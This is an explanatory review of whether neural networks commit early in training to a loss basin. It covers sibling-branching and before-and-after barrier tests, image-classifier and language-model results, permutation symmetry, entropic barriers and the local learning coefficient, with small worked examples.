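# Late transitions in neural network training and the claim that networks commit early to a basin

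## The claim, and two tests that can count against it

Early basin commitment is the claim that a short early part of training fixes the region in which a neural network will finish. The claim comes from experiments on image classifiers and now appears as background in work on model merging, privacy and fine-tuning. Several well-known events late in training seem hard to reconcile with it.

A neural network uses a long list of numbers, its weights, to turn an input into an output. ResNet-20, a small image classifier used in many of these experiments, has about 274,000 weights, and large language models have billions. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones. Training loss is the loss on the examples used for training, and test loss is the loss on examples not used for training. The standard training procedure is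 stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of training examples, computes which change in the weights would lower the loss on that batch most steeply, and moves the weights a little in that direction. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. Because the batches come in random order, two runs that start from identical weights soon have different weights.

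If each weight is a coordinate, a network with 274,000 weights is a point in a space of 274,000 dimensions. A training run is a path through this weight space, and the loss gives each point a height, which is why researchers talk about valleys, ridges and basins. They save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein trained 45 new runs of small language models, with nine random seeds at each of five sizes, and released about 7,000 checkpoints, or roughly 150 per run.

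### The weak form and the strong form

In its weak form, the claim is only about which low-loss region a network ends in, not what it does on the way there. The standard evidence comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019), which found that past an early point in training, the order of the data no longer changed which region its image classifiers ended in. *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) put that point within two to three epochs for the networks it studied. *Model Merging* (2026) still describes the same experiment as revealing when a run "commits" to its minimum.

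The strong form adds that later training only refines the solution inside the chosen basin. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) explicitly hypothesizes that the optimizer first has to select a good basin and then solves an easy, effectively bowl-shaped problem within it. The paper studies private training, which adds noise to every step so that the finished model reveals little about any single example. The researchers tested when in training to use a limited number of epochs with little or no privacy noise, and the start was best in every setting they tried.

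*Inference and Interference* (Watson, Gan and colleagues, 2023) tested that idea by splitting training into two parts and using ordinary or private SGD in each, which gives four combinations. The method used in the second part determined the final loss, whichever method came first. Private runs also jumped from one basin to another. These results count against the strong form of the claim for private training, where the noise is far larger than usual. They are weaker evidence against it elsewhere, because ordinary SGD settled into a basin quickly in the same experiments and stayed there.

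*How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for nearly the opposite view in language models. In its account, early training mostly moves the network toward lower loss, and the choice of basin becomes sensitive to the noise level late in training. The noise level grows with the learning rate (the size of each step) and shrinks with the batch size.

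### The late changes that look like counterexamples

A transition here is a change in what a network computes or can do that is fast compared with the training before and after it. The best-known case is grokking, in which a network fits its training examples, performs poorly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to generalize. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) models this as noise carrying the network over a barrier, which the strong form of the claim rules out. Loss spikes are another candidate. The loss rises sharply, sometimes long after the network has fitted its data, and training may then settle somewhere with lower curvature.

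In transformers, the architecture behind current language models, components called induction heads form partway through training. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predict the token that followed it. Language model pretraining also has abrupt changes on a broader scale. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of runs with different seeds converge sharply, then diverge sharply, and slowly reconverge only in the larger models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task, can send copies of one language model into different basins. Post-training, the supervised, preference-based or reinforcement training that developers apply to a pretrained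 language model, may or may not move it out of the basin where pretraining left it.

A short move within one basin might be enough to produce a sudden change in behaviour, so such a change does not by itself refute the claim that networks commit early to a basin. To test the claim, we need a way to tell whether two points in weight space lie in the same basin.

### The loss barrier

The usual instrument is a straight line. Take two weight settings a and b, and mix them weight by weight: the point (1−α)a + αb is a when α is 0, b when α is 1, and the plain average of the two when α is one half. Write L for the loss. The loss barrier between a and b is

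max over α from 0 to 1 of: L((1−α)a + αb) − [(1−α)L(a) + αL(b)]

The part in square brackets gives the straight line between the losses at the two ends. The barrier is the largest amount by which the actual loss exceeds that line.

Suppose a has loss 0.10, b has loss 0.14, and their average has loss 0.62. The straight-line value at the midpoint is 0.12, so the excess there is 0.62 − 0.12 = 0.50. The barrier is therefore at least 0.50, and it may be higher because the excess may peak elsewhere on the line. Researchers evaluate a few dozen points on the line (Frankle and colleagues used 30), so a measured barrier can be slightly lower than the true one.

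Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) use a one-dimensional example in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* to show how barriers arise. The network has a single weight θ and the loss (θ−1)²(θ+1)². The loss is zero at θ = 1 and at θ = −1, and it is 1 at θ = 0, so two perfect solutions have a barrier of height 1 between them. For real networks, they derive an approximation in which the barrier between two minima grows with the square of the distance between them and with the curvature along the line. Two checkpoints saved a few steps apart will therefore show almost no barrier whatever the landscape looks like, because any smooth surface is nearly flat over a short enough distance.

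Two trained networks are linearly mode connected if there is no barrier, within a stated tolerance, along the straight line between their weights. Frankle and colleagues measure classification error instead of loss, and require the highest error along the line to be less than 2% above the mean error of the two networks. A linear basin is a set of low-loss weight settings joined to one another by such lines. Other researchers draw the boundaries of a basin differently. Some allow curved paths, and *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) examines which low-loss paths noisy training would actually take.

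A barrier is measured along the straight line between two checkpoints, and SGD never follows that line. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, starting weights, optimizer and architecture, and found that the shape of the loss between a run's first and last weights did not reliably predict its test accuracy. So a barrier between two checkpoints shows that they lie in different linear basins, but doesn't show whether the optimizer had to pass through higher loss to get from one to the other.

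### Two tests

In the sibling test, researchers copy a checkpoint, train the copies to the end with different data order, and measure the barrier between the end points. If there is no barrier, the copies were already committed to the same basin when they branched. Copies that branch at the very last step pass trivially, so only passing from an early checkpoint supports the claim. The result also depends on how the copies are disturbed. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) keeps the data order identical and changes the weights of one copy slightly instead. A large enough change can separate copies that would stay in the same basin under ordinary training noise.

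The before-and-after test needs only one run. It measures the barrier between a checkpoint from before a transition and another from after it. A barrier means that the run moved from one linear basin to another.

Success on the sibling test does not prove that the network was already inside its final basin when the siblings split. Singh and colleagues compare siblings to two hikers who lose each other in fog on the way down a mountain. If they part near the summit, they may come down on opposite sides. If they part lower, on the same flank, both reach the same valley and can find each other on level ground, even though they were still on the mountainside when they parted.

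Measurements on image classifiers show the gap between the two tests. For VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues found no barrier between siblings that branched at about step 1,000 of 63,000. Frankle (2020), in *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"*, then drew lines from checkpoints of a single run to that run's end point, and for VGG-16 a barrier remained until about step 8,000. For the larger ResNet-50, the two points came roughly 20% and 44% of the way through training. For ResNet-20, they coincided at about step 2,000. One study measured error and the other loss, so the exact steps aren't closely comparable, but that is unlikely to explain the eightfold difference for VGG-16. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) cites such barriers as the reason it is "tenuous" to claim, as the natural story does, that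 a run enters a bowl-shaped basin and stays there.

The two tests together have four possible outcomes. Both the point where the siblings branch and the "before" checkpoint must fall after the supposed commitment and before the transition. Otherwise, a barrier only shows that early training is unsettled, which nobody disputes.

| Barrier between siblings? | Barrier between before and after? | What happened | Consequence for the claim |
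|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Refinement in one basin | Both forms survive |
| No | Yes | A fixed route into another linear basin | The weak form survives, the strong form fails |
| Yes | No | A forking connected region | The destination was still open, though every branch stays connected to the parent |
| Yes | Yes | An open choice between basins | Both forms fail |

In the forking region, there is a barrier between the siblings even though the loss is flat along the straight line from the parent to each sibling's end point. This can happen in a network with two weights, x and y, and the loss x²y², which is zero everywhere on both axes. If the parent is at the origin, one sibling can drift along the x-axis to (2, 0) while the other drifts along the y-axis to (0, 2). The line from the parent to each sibling is flat, but the loss rises to 1 at (1, 1), the midpoint between the siblings. Whether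 this outcome counts against early commitment depends on the definition of a basin. The siblings are in different linear basins, but a bent path through the origin joins them without any rise in loss.

### Training loss or test loss

The L in the formula can be training loss or test loss, and the two can give different answers. A mixture of two networks may still fit the training examples but misjudge new ones, or the reverse. Lin and Wang (2026) give a clear example in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*. They briefly changed the strength of a penalty on large weights during a grokking run, let training continue, and compared the altered run with the original at the moment each reached the same test accuracy. The test-loss barrier stayed near zero for most of the range of starting times they tried, but the training-loss barrier collapsed only for changes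 made late. Someone who measured only test loss would have dated the commitment much too early.

Training loss is the better choice for questions about where the optimizer can go, because it is the surface on which training takes place. Kwok and colleagues report it for that reason. Test loss is relevant to whether the networks along the line generalize alike.

A sloping baseline also complicates the before-and-after test. Suppose the test loss is 5.0 before a transition and 0.1 after it, and the midpoint has a loss of 4.0. The straight-line value there is 2.55, so the formula gives a barrier of at least 1.45, even though the loss may fall all the way along the line. In that case Vlaar and Frankle would report no barrier, because they count only an actual rise in loss. The slope can also hide a small hill, because a hill that stays below the straight-line value adds nothing to the barrier.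 Neither problem arises when the training loss is close to zero at both ends, because the baseline is then flat and near zero, and any excess is a real hill under either definition. Grokking therefore suits the test unusually well, since the network has already fitted its training data before the transition begins.

### Networks that differ only in the order of their units

A barrier between two networks means very little if it arises only because their hidden units are in a different order. Hidden units, the intermediate quantities a network computes between input and output, have no natural order. If two units in a layer are swapped, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them, the network computes exactly the same function from a different point in weight space. This is called permutation symmetry, and a layer of 128 units has 128! possible orderings. For example, a network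 with two hidden units can return whatever number comes in if one unit passes on positive inputs and the other passes on negative inputs. The first unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1 and 1, and the second has −1 and −1. Swapping the units leaves the function unchanged, but the average of the original and swapped networks has every weight equal to zero and returns zero for every input.

Researchers who compare independently trained networks therefore often reorder the units of one network to match the other's as closely as possible before measuring the barrier, a step called permutation alignment. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) describes a conjecture that all the minima SGD finds would be linearly connected after the right reordering. Yunis reports that later work supported this for wide networks but not for standard ResNets. Siblings start with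 their units in the same order, so there is less reason to expect a mismatch between them. Kwok and colleagues still tested for one and found that reordering the units did not lower the barriers between their ResNet-20 siblings. A better matching method might lower them, though Kwok and colleagues think this unlikely. The siblings' internal representations had also diverged.

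## When branched training runs stop diverging

The main evidence for early commitment is the sibling test. Researchers first ran it on a range of networks in 2019, and have since varied the noise, the size of the disturbance, the number of siblings and the checkpoint the siblings start from. The basic finding has held up, but it is narrower than the claim people often draw from it.

### The first branching experiments

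Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter trained small networks from the same starting weights on non-overlapping parts of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and found that error did not rise along the straight line between the trained weights. Frankle and colleagues later asked whether larger networks behave the same way from the start of training and, if not, when they begin to.

They ran the sibling test from many branch points, giving the copies different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They used three sets of starting weights for each network and three data orders for each set. When the copies branched at the very start, only the smallest network passed. For the others, error in the middle of the line rose to the level of random guessing. With later branch points, the barrier shrank and eventually disappeared.

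| Network | Training data | Siblings connected from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photograph collection) | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% |

"Early" can therefore mean anywhere from initialization to a fifth of the way through training. Singh and colleagues later put the usual figure at around 10%, between the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results. The number of weights doesn't explain why some networks take longer than others, since VGG-16 has about fifty times as many as ResNet-20 and its runs stop diverging sooner. Harder data may delay the point where runs stop diverging, but five networks are too few to establish that.

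The table uses test error, but the two ImageNet networks gave different results on training data. The siblings of ResNet-50 became connected later than epoch 18, and those of Inception-v3 did not become connected at any branch point tried. For the three smaller networks, training and test error gave the same result. So the evidence for very early commitment on the training loss surface comes from the small networks.

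Siblings that branch later have less time to drift apart, which could shrink the barrier even if nothing about the network had changed. To test this, Frankle and colleagues trained every pair of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 siblings for a full-length run after the split, restarting the learning rate schedule from the beginning. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment.

Frankle and colleagues also used the measure to study why some pruned networks, which have had most of their weights removed, can be trained to full accuracy and others can't. The sparsest ones reached full accuracy only when their siblings ended up connected. Others have since reproduced the basic result, including *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, which also found that the curvature still peaked between siblings that had branched late enough to have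 no loss barrier between them.

### A chaotic phase and a calmer one

Fort and colleagues repeated the branching experiment in 2020 and measured several other quantities besides the barrier. Their main network was ResNet-20, trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. It took two to three epochs, or five at most, for siblings to become connected, which is 1% to 2.5% of training.

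They wanted to know what else changes at that point. One way to find out is to replace the network with a linear approximation around its current weights. Write f(x, w) for the output on input x with weights w, and w₀ for the weights at the moment of replacement. Then

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w₀) + ∇f(x, w₀) · (w − w₀)

The gradient ∇f(x, w₀) lists how much the output would change if each weight moved slightly. In the approximation this list is frozen, so it acts as a fixed set of input features, and training only changes how the network combines them. The neural tangent kernel compares two inputs by taking the dot product of their gradients, which measures how much a small training step on one input would change the output on the other. If the kernel changes during training, the network is still changing its features.

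The kernel changed quickly in the first few epochs, slowed as the barrier between sibling runs disappeared, and then kept changing at a low, steady speed for the rest of training. The same happened when Fort and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, so the usual late reductions in learning rate do not explain the slowdown.

The frozen version gives a rough test of the strong form of the claim. If the rest of training is an easy, bowl-shaped problem, freezing the features just after the basin is settled should raise the error only slightly. Freezing them after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of what it was when they were frozen at the start. But the frozen version matched full training only when the features were frozen at epoch 30 to 90, or 15% to 45% of the way through. On these networks, useful changes to the features continued for at least ten times as long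 as it took to settle the basin.

Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network at a very low learning rate, and after the first few epochs it did no better than the frozen one. The network's remaining gains therefore depended on large steps. This does not refute the strong form, since a network can change its features a good deal without leaving a basin, but "refines" has to include such changes. Siblings in the same basin also continued to disagree on some test images, although less so the later they had branched.

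All the networks in both studies are image classifiers, and none has a known late transition. This is the most serious gap in the evidence, because a network that improves steadily after epoch 3 tells us little about how a network on the verge of an abrupt change would behave. Runs branched before grokking test that case more directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) also branched language model pretraining runs, resuming them from saved weights and optimizer state with the remaining data reordered. It then compared the spread between parent and branch with the spread between independent runs. Spread does not measure a loss barrier, however, so this comparison alone cannot show whether two models are in the same basin.

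### Changing a single weight

Ordinary training noise acts at every step after the split, so the original experiments could not separate the effect of the network's state at the branch point from the effect of later noise. Kwok and colleagues removed this noise, including variation in hardware rounding, so that two undisturbed copies finished identical. They then changed the weights of one copy once, at a chosen time and by a chosen amount.

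They expressed the size of the change as a percentage of the network's overall size at initialization. The results below are for a version of ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 for about 25,000 steps.

| When one copy was changed | Size of the change | Barrier at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | A single weight, by a tiny amount | Yes |
| At the start | 0.01% | Large |
| After 0.5% of training | 0.01% | Much smaller |
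| After 50% of training | 10% | Yes, but none for smaller changes |

The change to a single weight was much smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces, so a run repeated from the same starting weights can't be expected to reach the same basin unless the computation is fully deterministic. The sensitivity to such small changes drops within about 125 steps, well before the end of the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually to its full value.

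Kwok and colleagues looked for chaos in the technical sense, where a small difference between two runs grows exponentially. They found that neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially, and that the growth curves were nearly the same for small and large initial changes.

Kwok and colleagues changed the weights either by imitating one extra training step on a random batch or by adding random noise to all of them. At initialization, the direction of the change made little difference, and both kinds produced high barriers. Later in training, networks were more stable to the random noise, so a result obtained with one kind of change may not hold for another.

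These experiments measure how large a change training can absorb at each checkpoint and still reach the same basin. At initialization, even a tiny change to one weight is too large. By the middle of training, the network can absorb every change Kwok and colleagues tried below 10%. Networks become stable to ordinary noise early in training, as the 2019 and 2020 experiments detected, but a larger change can still send them to a different basin. The sibling test under ordinary noise cannot show whether a late transition involves such a change if the networks tested never go through a late transition.

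The training recipe also matters. Extending the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training made the network more stable. So did replacing ResNet-20 with ResNet-8, which has fewer but wider layers and a similar number of weights. Of the single changes tested, this one gave the most stability, possibly because very wide networks behave more like the linear approximation above. Since width and depth changed together, their effects can't be separated. Combining the wide network with the long warm-up helped further, but changes made at initialization still led to some barrier. The optimizer Adam made training less stable. The paper gives conflicting accounts of batch size, with larger batches improving stability in the main text but raising barriers in an appendix. Its accounts of weight decay, the penalty on large weights, conflict in a similar way.

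Training on different data can also separate copies of a network. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained two copies on separate halves of a data set while keeping the other sources of noise fixed. Nearly all their networks developed barriers, except those with a single hidden layer. Smaller learning rates and larger batches partly removed the barriers. In some cases the loss barrier was small but accuracy on the line between the copies still fell by up to 15%, so checking only the loss can be misleading. The copies received different data from initialization, when even a trivial change can separate them, so the experiment does not show whether new data would move a network out of a basin it had already settled in.

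### Starting from a pretrained model

If stability keeps increasing during training, a model that has been through a long pretraining run should be very hard to divert. Kwok and colleagues found this for small image classifiers. They pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and changed one copy near the very start of fine-tuning. For changes of up to 1%, the final barrier was 0.00. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 instead, it was at most 0.01. Models taken from very early in pretraining behaved more like untrained networks.

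The copies did not stay close together, though. In the first setting, a change of 0.001% left the two models about 39.4 units apart in weight space at the end of fine-tuning, and a change a thousand times larger left them 40.4 apart. Almost any disturbance sent the copies to clearly different points, all in the same linear basin. Distance in weight space is therefore a poor guide to whether two models are in the same basin.

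Language models gave different results. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERT, a set of reproductions of Google's language model BERT, from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The fully pretrained checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of the five tasks: QNLI, which asks whether one text answers another, and RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another. They also fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on grade-school mathematics problems, starting from checkpoints trained on 4 billion, 1.5 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The later checkpoints again led to higher barriers.

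Language may not be the deciding factor. Among four vision transformers (image models with an architecture similar to language models'), the one with an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as high as those of its otherwise matching counterpart. That extra round was a kind of fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer pretraining.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that the model may overfit to its pretraining data and become brittle. They point out that the final MultiBERT checkpoint did worst on QNLI and RTE before any fine-tuning. But the accuracies they compare are all between 44% and 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on two-choice questions. After fine-tuning, the final checkpoint was the most accurate of the three on both tasks despite its instability, reaching 91% on QNLI against 84% for the earliest.

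A simpler reason not to expect stability to carry over is that fine-tuning uses a new loss, which has a different surface. A model can be deep inside a basin of the pretraining loss and still be at a point where small differences between fine-tuning runs lead to different basins of the fine-tuning loss. The results show that commitment in one phase of training cannot be assumed for the next, and that more training does not always increase commitment, but they therefore don't show that language models fail to commit during pretraining.

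### More than two siblings

A flat line between two siblings does not show what the surrounding region looks like. In *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022) branched many siblings from one checkpoint and examined the convex hull of their end points, which is the set of all mixtures of those end points with non-negative shares that add up to one. With three siblings A, B and C, for example, one point in the hull is 0.5A + 0.3B + 0.2C.

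They drew random mixtures and compared each one's training loss with the nearest end point's. As a control, they took a step of the same length from that end point in a random direction. When the siblings had branched late enough, the mixtures almost always had lower loss than the end point, and the random steps almost always had higher loss. This held for three image classifiers and for SIREN, a network trained to reproduce an audio waveform. For one classifier they used more than 300 end points, and the low-loss region extended in as many independent directions as that number allows. For the ResNet they had fewer than ten, because each sibling requires a full training run. The siblings were about as far from one another as from their branch point, so the low loss between them is not just due to closeness.

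This is the best evidence that the destination is a real basin, wide and bowl-like in many directions, but it is weaker evidence of when the network enters it. If training crossed into a bowl-shaped region at a definite moment, the shape of the surface around the network should change at that moment. Yunis and colleagues compared the most negative curvature at the network's current position with the most positive, and checked whether the loss between two possible next steps was bowl-shaped. By both measures, the surface looked nearly bowl-shaped for most of training, including the period *before* siblings became connected, and neither measure changed visibly when they did. They acknowledge that they may have sampled too sparsely to catch a change. They interpret the results to mean that runs diverge gradually rather than at a single point.

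The loss at the branch point is another reason to distinguish where a network will end up from where it is now. Training curves in Yunis's 2026 thesis show that siblings become connected long before the loss has converged, and often before it has fallen by half. A network whose loss is still that high is not yet in any set of low-loss weights, so it cannot already be in its final basin. This fits the earlier finding that, for some networks, a barrier remains between the parent and its own end point well after siblings have stopped diverging.

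Siblings that share a basin can still differ in which examples they classify correctly. For the two classifiers that did not fit their training data perfectly, Yunis and colleagues found that the share of training examples that every sibling in a hull got right was well below the accuracy of any one sibling. Mixtures of the siblings were also more accurate than the siblings themselves.

The thesis suggests that what siblings have in common may be the strongest directions in their weight matrices. Each layer's weight matrix can be broken down into pairs of input and output directions, called singular vectors, ranked by how strongly the layer links them. Siblings shared a few of the strongest directions only when there was no barrier between them. Runs that received the same data order after the split but shared no early training had a barrier between them, and their strongest directions were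 not alike. The strongest directions also settle earlier in training than the weaker ones. This evidence is a correlation, but if early training fixes only a few strong directions, a network could be committed to its basin while much of its internal structure could still change.

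## What counts as a basin in a degenerate loss landscape

The tests so far measure loss along straight lines, so they use "basin" in a narrow sense. Neural networks rarely have basins in the ordinary sense of an isolated bowl, where loss rises in every direction from a single lowest point. They have more weights than they need, and some combinations of weights can change without affecting the output. The loss stays flat in those directions, so the best settings form curves and surfaces instead of separate points. Researchers call such a landscape degenerate, and they have at least four ways of deciding which parts of it belong to the same basin.

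The smallest useful example has two weights. The network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and its only training example has input 1 and correct output 1. Its loss is

L = (w₁w₂ − 1)²/2

The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1. These points form a curve with two branches, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. At any point on the curve, the loss has no curvature along the branch and a curvature of w₁² + w₂² across it. The curvature across the branch is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), although both networks compute the same function.

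Deeper networks can have more separate pieces. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proved that the zero-loss settings of a linear network with l layers of square weight matrices form 2^(l−1) separate pieces, however wide the layers are. With three layers of one weight each, there are four pieces, but adding a skip connection that carries the input around the first two layers reduces the number to three.

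### Straight lines and curved paths

The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) lie on the same branch. Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), where the loss is (1.5625 − 1)²/2, or about 0.16. Both ends have zero loss, so the loss barrier is about 0.16. With any tolerance smaller than the barrier, the two points are in different linear basins. But the network can move from one to the other with no rise in loss by shrinking w₁ and growing w₂ so that their product stays at 1.

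The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are on different branches. Their midpoint is the origin, where the loss is 0.5. Every path between the two points meets this barrier, because both weights have to pass through zero to change sign, and the loss is 0.5 whenever either weight is zero.

Two points belong to the same connected low-loss region if some path between them, straight or curved, stays below a chosen loss threshold. The two-weight network has two such regions, one around each branch, when the threshold is under 0.5, and only one when it is higher.

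The height of the barrier on a straight line between two minima is not enough to determine whether a curved low-loss path connects them. The points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) are on the same branch, but the loss at their midpoint is about 300. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* proved that barriers within one connected set of minima can also be arbitrarily high in much larger networks, if scaling up one of the last two layers can cancel scaling down the other. The barriers can grow without limit only if the weights do. The barrier also depends on how sharply the low-loss path bends. If the bend is gentle, the midpoint of the straight line lies within about κD²/8 of the path, where κ is the path's maximum curvature and D is the distance between its ends.

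Linear basins can also overlap. The barrier between (1, 1) and either (2, 0.5) or (0.5, 2) is only about 0.008. With a tolerance of 0.01, (1, 1) shares a linear basin with each of those points, but they do not share one with each other. A run that drifts along a curved valley can therefore have no barrier between neighbouring checkpoints and still have one between its first and last.

In 2018, two groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found that curved paths of nearly constant loss connect the solutions of separate training runs, a property called mode connectivity. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) lists it among the few features that set deep learning apart from other methods. Theorists have also proved versions of it for particular kinds of network. In one result, the parameter settings with loss below any given value form a single connected region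 if the first hidden layer is wider than the number of training examples and the later layers narrow toward the output.

If all low-loss parameter settings are connected, defining a basin only as a connected low-loss region puts every run in the same basin at the end of training. The claim that networks commit early to a basin is then true but uninformative about training, because no late transition could be evidence against it.

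### Barriers made by noise

A path of low loss is not necessarily one that training will follow. An entropic barrier is a stretch of such a path that noisy training tends to avoid because it is narrower or more sharply curved. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* illustrates the mechanism with the loss

V(x, y) = ½·g(y)·x²

Here y is the position along a valley, x is the distance from its floor, and g(y) is the curvature across it. The floor is level, since the loss is zero wherever x is zero. Noise repeatedly moves the network off the floor, to an average squared distance of T/g(y), where T is the noise level. Whenever the network is off the floor, the slope pushes it slightly along the valley, toward places where g is smaller. Averaged over many steps, this push has the same effect as if the floor had a height proportional to T·ln g(y), and it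 disappears when there is no noise.

In the two-weight valley, the curvature w₁² + w₂² is lowest on each branch at the point nearest the origin. Adding equal noise to both weights would therefore push (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) toward (1, 1), and so would a penalty on large weights. No entropic barrier separates the two points, because the valley is widest at (1, 1), between them.

The researchers found the opposite shape in their experiments. They trained Wide ResNet-16-4, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from several random starts and looked for low-loss paths between the trained networks. To find a path, they placed a chain of networks along the straight line between two trained networks, linked neighbours with simulated springs, and moved each one sideways from the chain to lower its loss. They added more networks wherever the loss between neighbours was still too high. The loss along the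 finished paths was nearly flat and often lower than at the ends, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends, both in the most curved direction and in total.

To see whether this affects training, they started networks partway along a path and trained them with SGD, moving them back onto the path after every 15 steps. The networks drifted back to the nearer end, even where this raised the loss slightly. Smaller batches and larger learning rates, which both increase noise, made the drift faster, as expected if noise causes it. The drift was also stronger with Adam or momentum than with plain SGD. Without the correction, the networks left the path. The experiment therefore shows which way noise pushes networks along one path, but not that an unconstrained network would return to the same minimum.

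The same study found the curvature peak between late-branching siblings mentioned earlier. To compare this peak with the loss barrier, the researchers divided the highest value by the lowest along the line between ResNet-20 siblings, for both loss and curvature. The ratio was larger for loss when the siblings branched early and larger for curvature when they branched later. A ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern. Entropic barriers therefore persist for later branching times than loss barriers do. If noise confines networks to these smaller regions, they settle into their final region later than the sibling test suggests.

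It is less clear how strongly the curvature peak confines runs, because the ratio shows that the peak exists but not how long a run would take to get past it. The researchers describe crossing as extremely unlikely rather than impossible, and they measured drift toward the ends rather than crossing times. They acknowledge that their search method may favour certain kinds of path, though the straight lines between siblings gave similar curvature profiles.

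### The local learning coefficient

Curvature is a poor measure of how much low-loss space surrounds a solution if the loss is flat in some directions. The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures instead how the volume of that space shrinks as the tolerance for extra loss shrinks. It comes from singular learning theory, the work of the statistician Sumio Watanabe on models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted his definition to the neighbourhood of a single minimum. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As ε approaches zero,

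V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases.

With one weight and the loss w², the loss is below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC, λ, is 1/2. With the loss w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4. Reducing the tolerance ε from 1 to 0.0001 shrinks the first interval from 2 to 0.02, but the second only from 2 to 0.2. A lower LLC means that the low-loss region shrinks more slowly as the tolerance decreases.

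The multiplicity m matters where flat directions cross. The loss x²y², the earlier example of a forking region, is zero on both axes. On the axes away from the origin, λ is 1/2 and m is 1. At the origin, λ is still 1/2 but m is 2, and the extra logarithm reflects the additional low-loss volume where the axes meet.

λ is d/2 for an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, which would be 1 for a network with two weights. It is 1/2 everywhere on the two-weight valley because only one direction raises the loss. The LLC is the same at (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (−1, −1), even though the last point is on a separate branch. Researchers can use it to rank neighbourhoods by how degenerate they are, but not to find where one basin ends and another begins.

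Lau and colleagues proved that the LLC does not change under a smooth, reversible change of coordinates, whereas curvature does, which is why curvature differs between (1, 1) and (2, 0.5). The LLC's invariance is an advantage when comparing the complexity of two solutions. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* defends using curvature to study how SGD moves, on the grounds that SGD takes its steps in the actual weights and the curvature in those coordinates governs its movement.

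To estimate the LLC of a real network, Lau and colleagues let a noisy version of SGD explore the surrounding weights while a weak pull keeps it near the starting point. With n training examples, the estimate is

λ ≈ (n / log n) · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at the starting point)

Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) were checked against known values in linear networks with up to 100 million weights. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower LLC estimates. This fits the idea that noisier training favours more degenerate regions.

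The estimates have two weaknesses for work on transitions. The definition applies at a minimum, and a checkpoint from the middle of training is usually not at one. The result also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. As *Almost Bayesian* (2025) explains, the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients within it, so enlarging the neighbourhood can lower the value but not raise it. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) instead estimates the volume itself at a fixed tolerance, which also works far from a minimum. Volume can differ between points that have the same LLC. In the two-weight valley, for example, the strip of settings within a small tolerance is about 1.5 times as wide at (1, 1) as at (2, 0.5).

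### From sample size to training time

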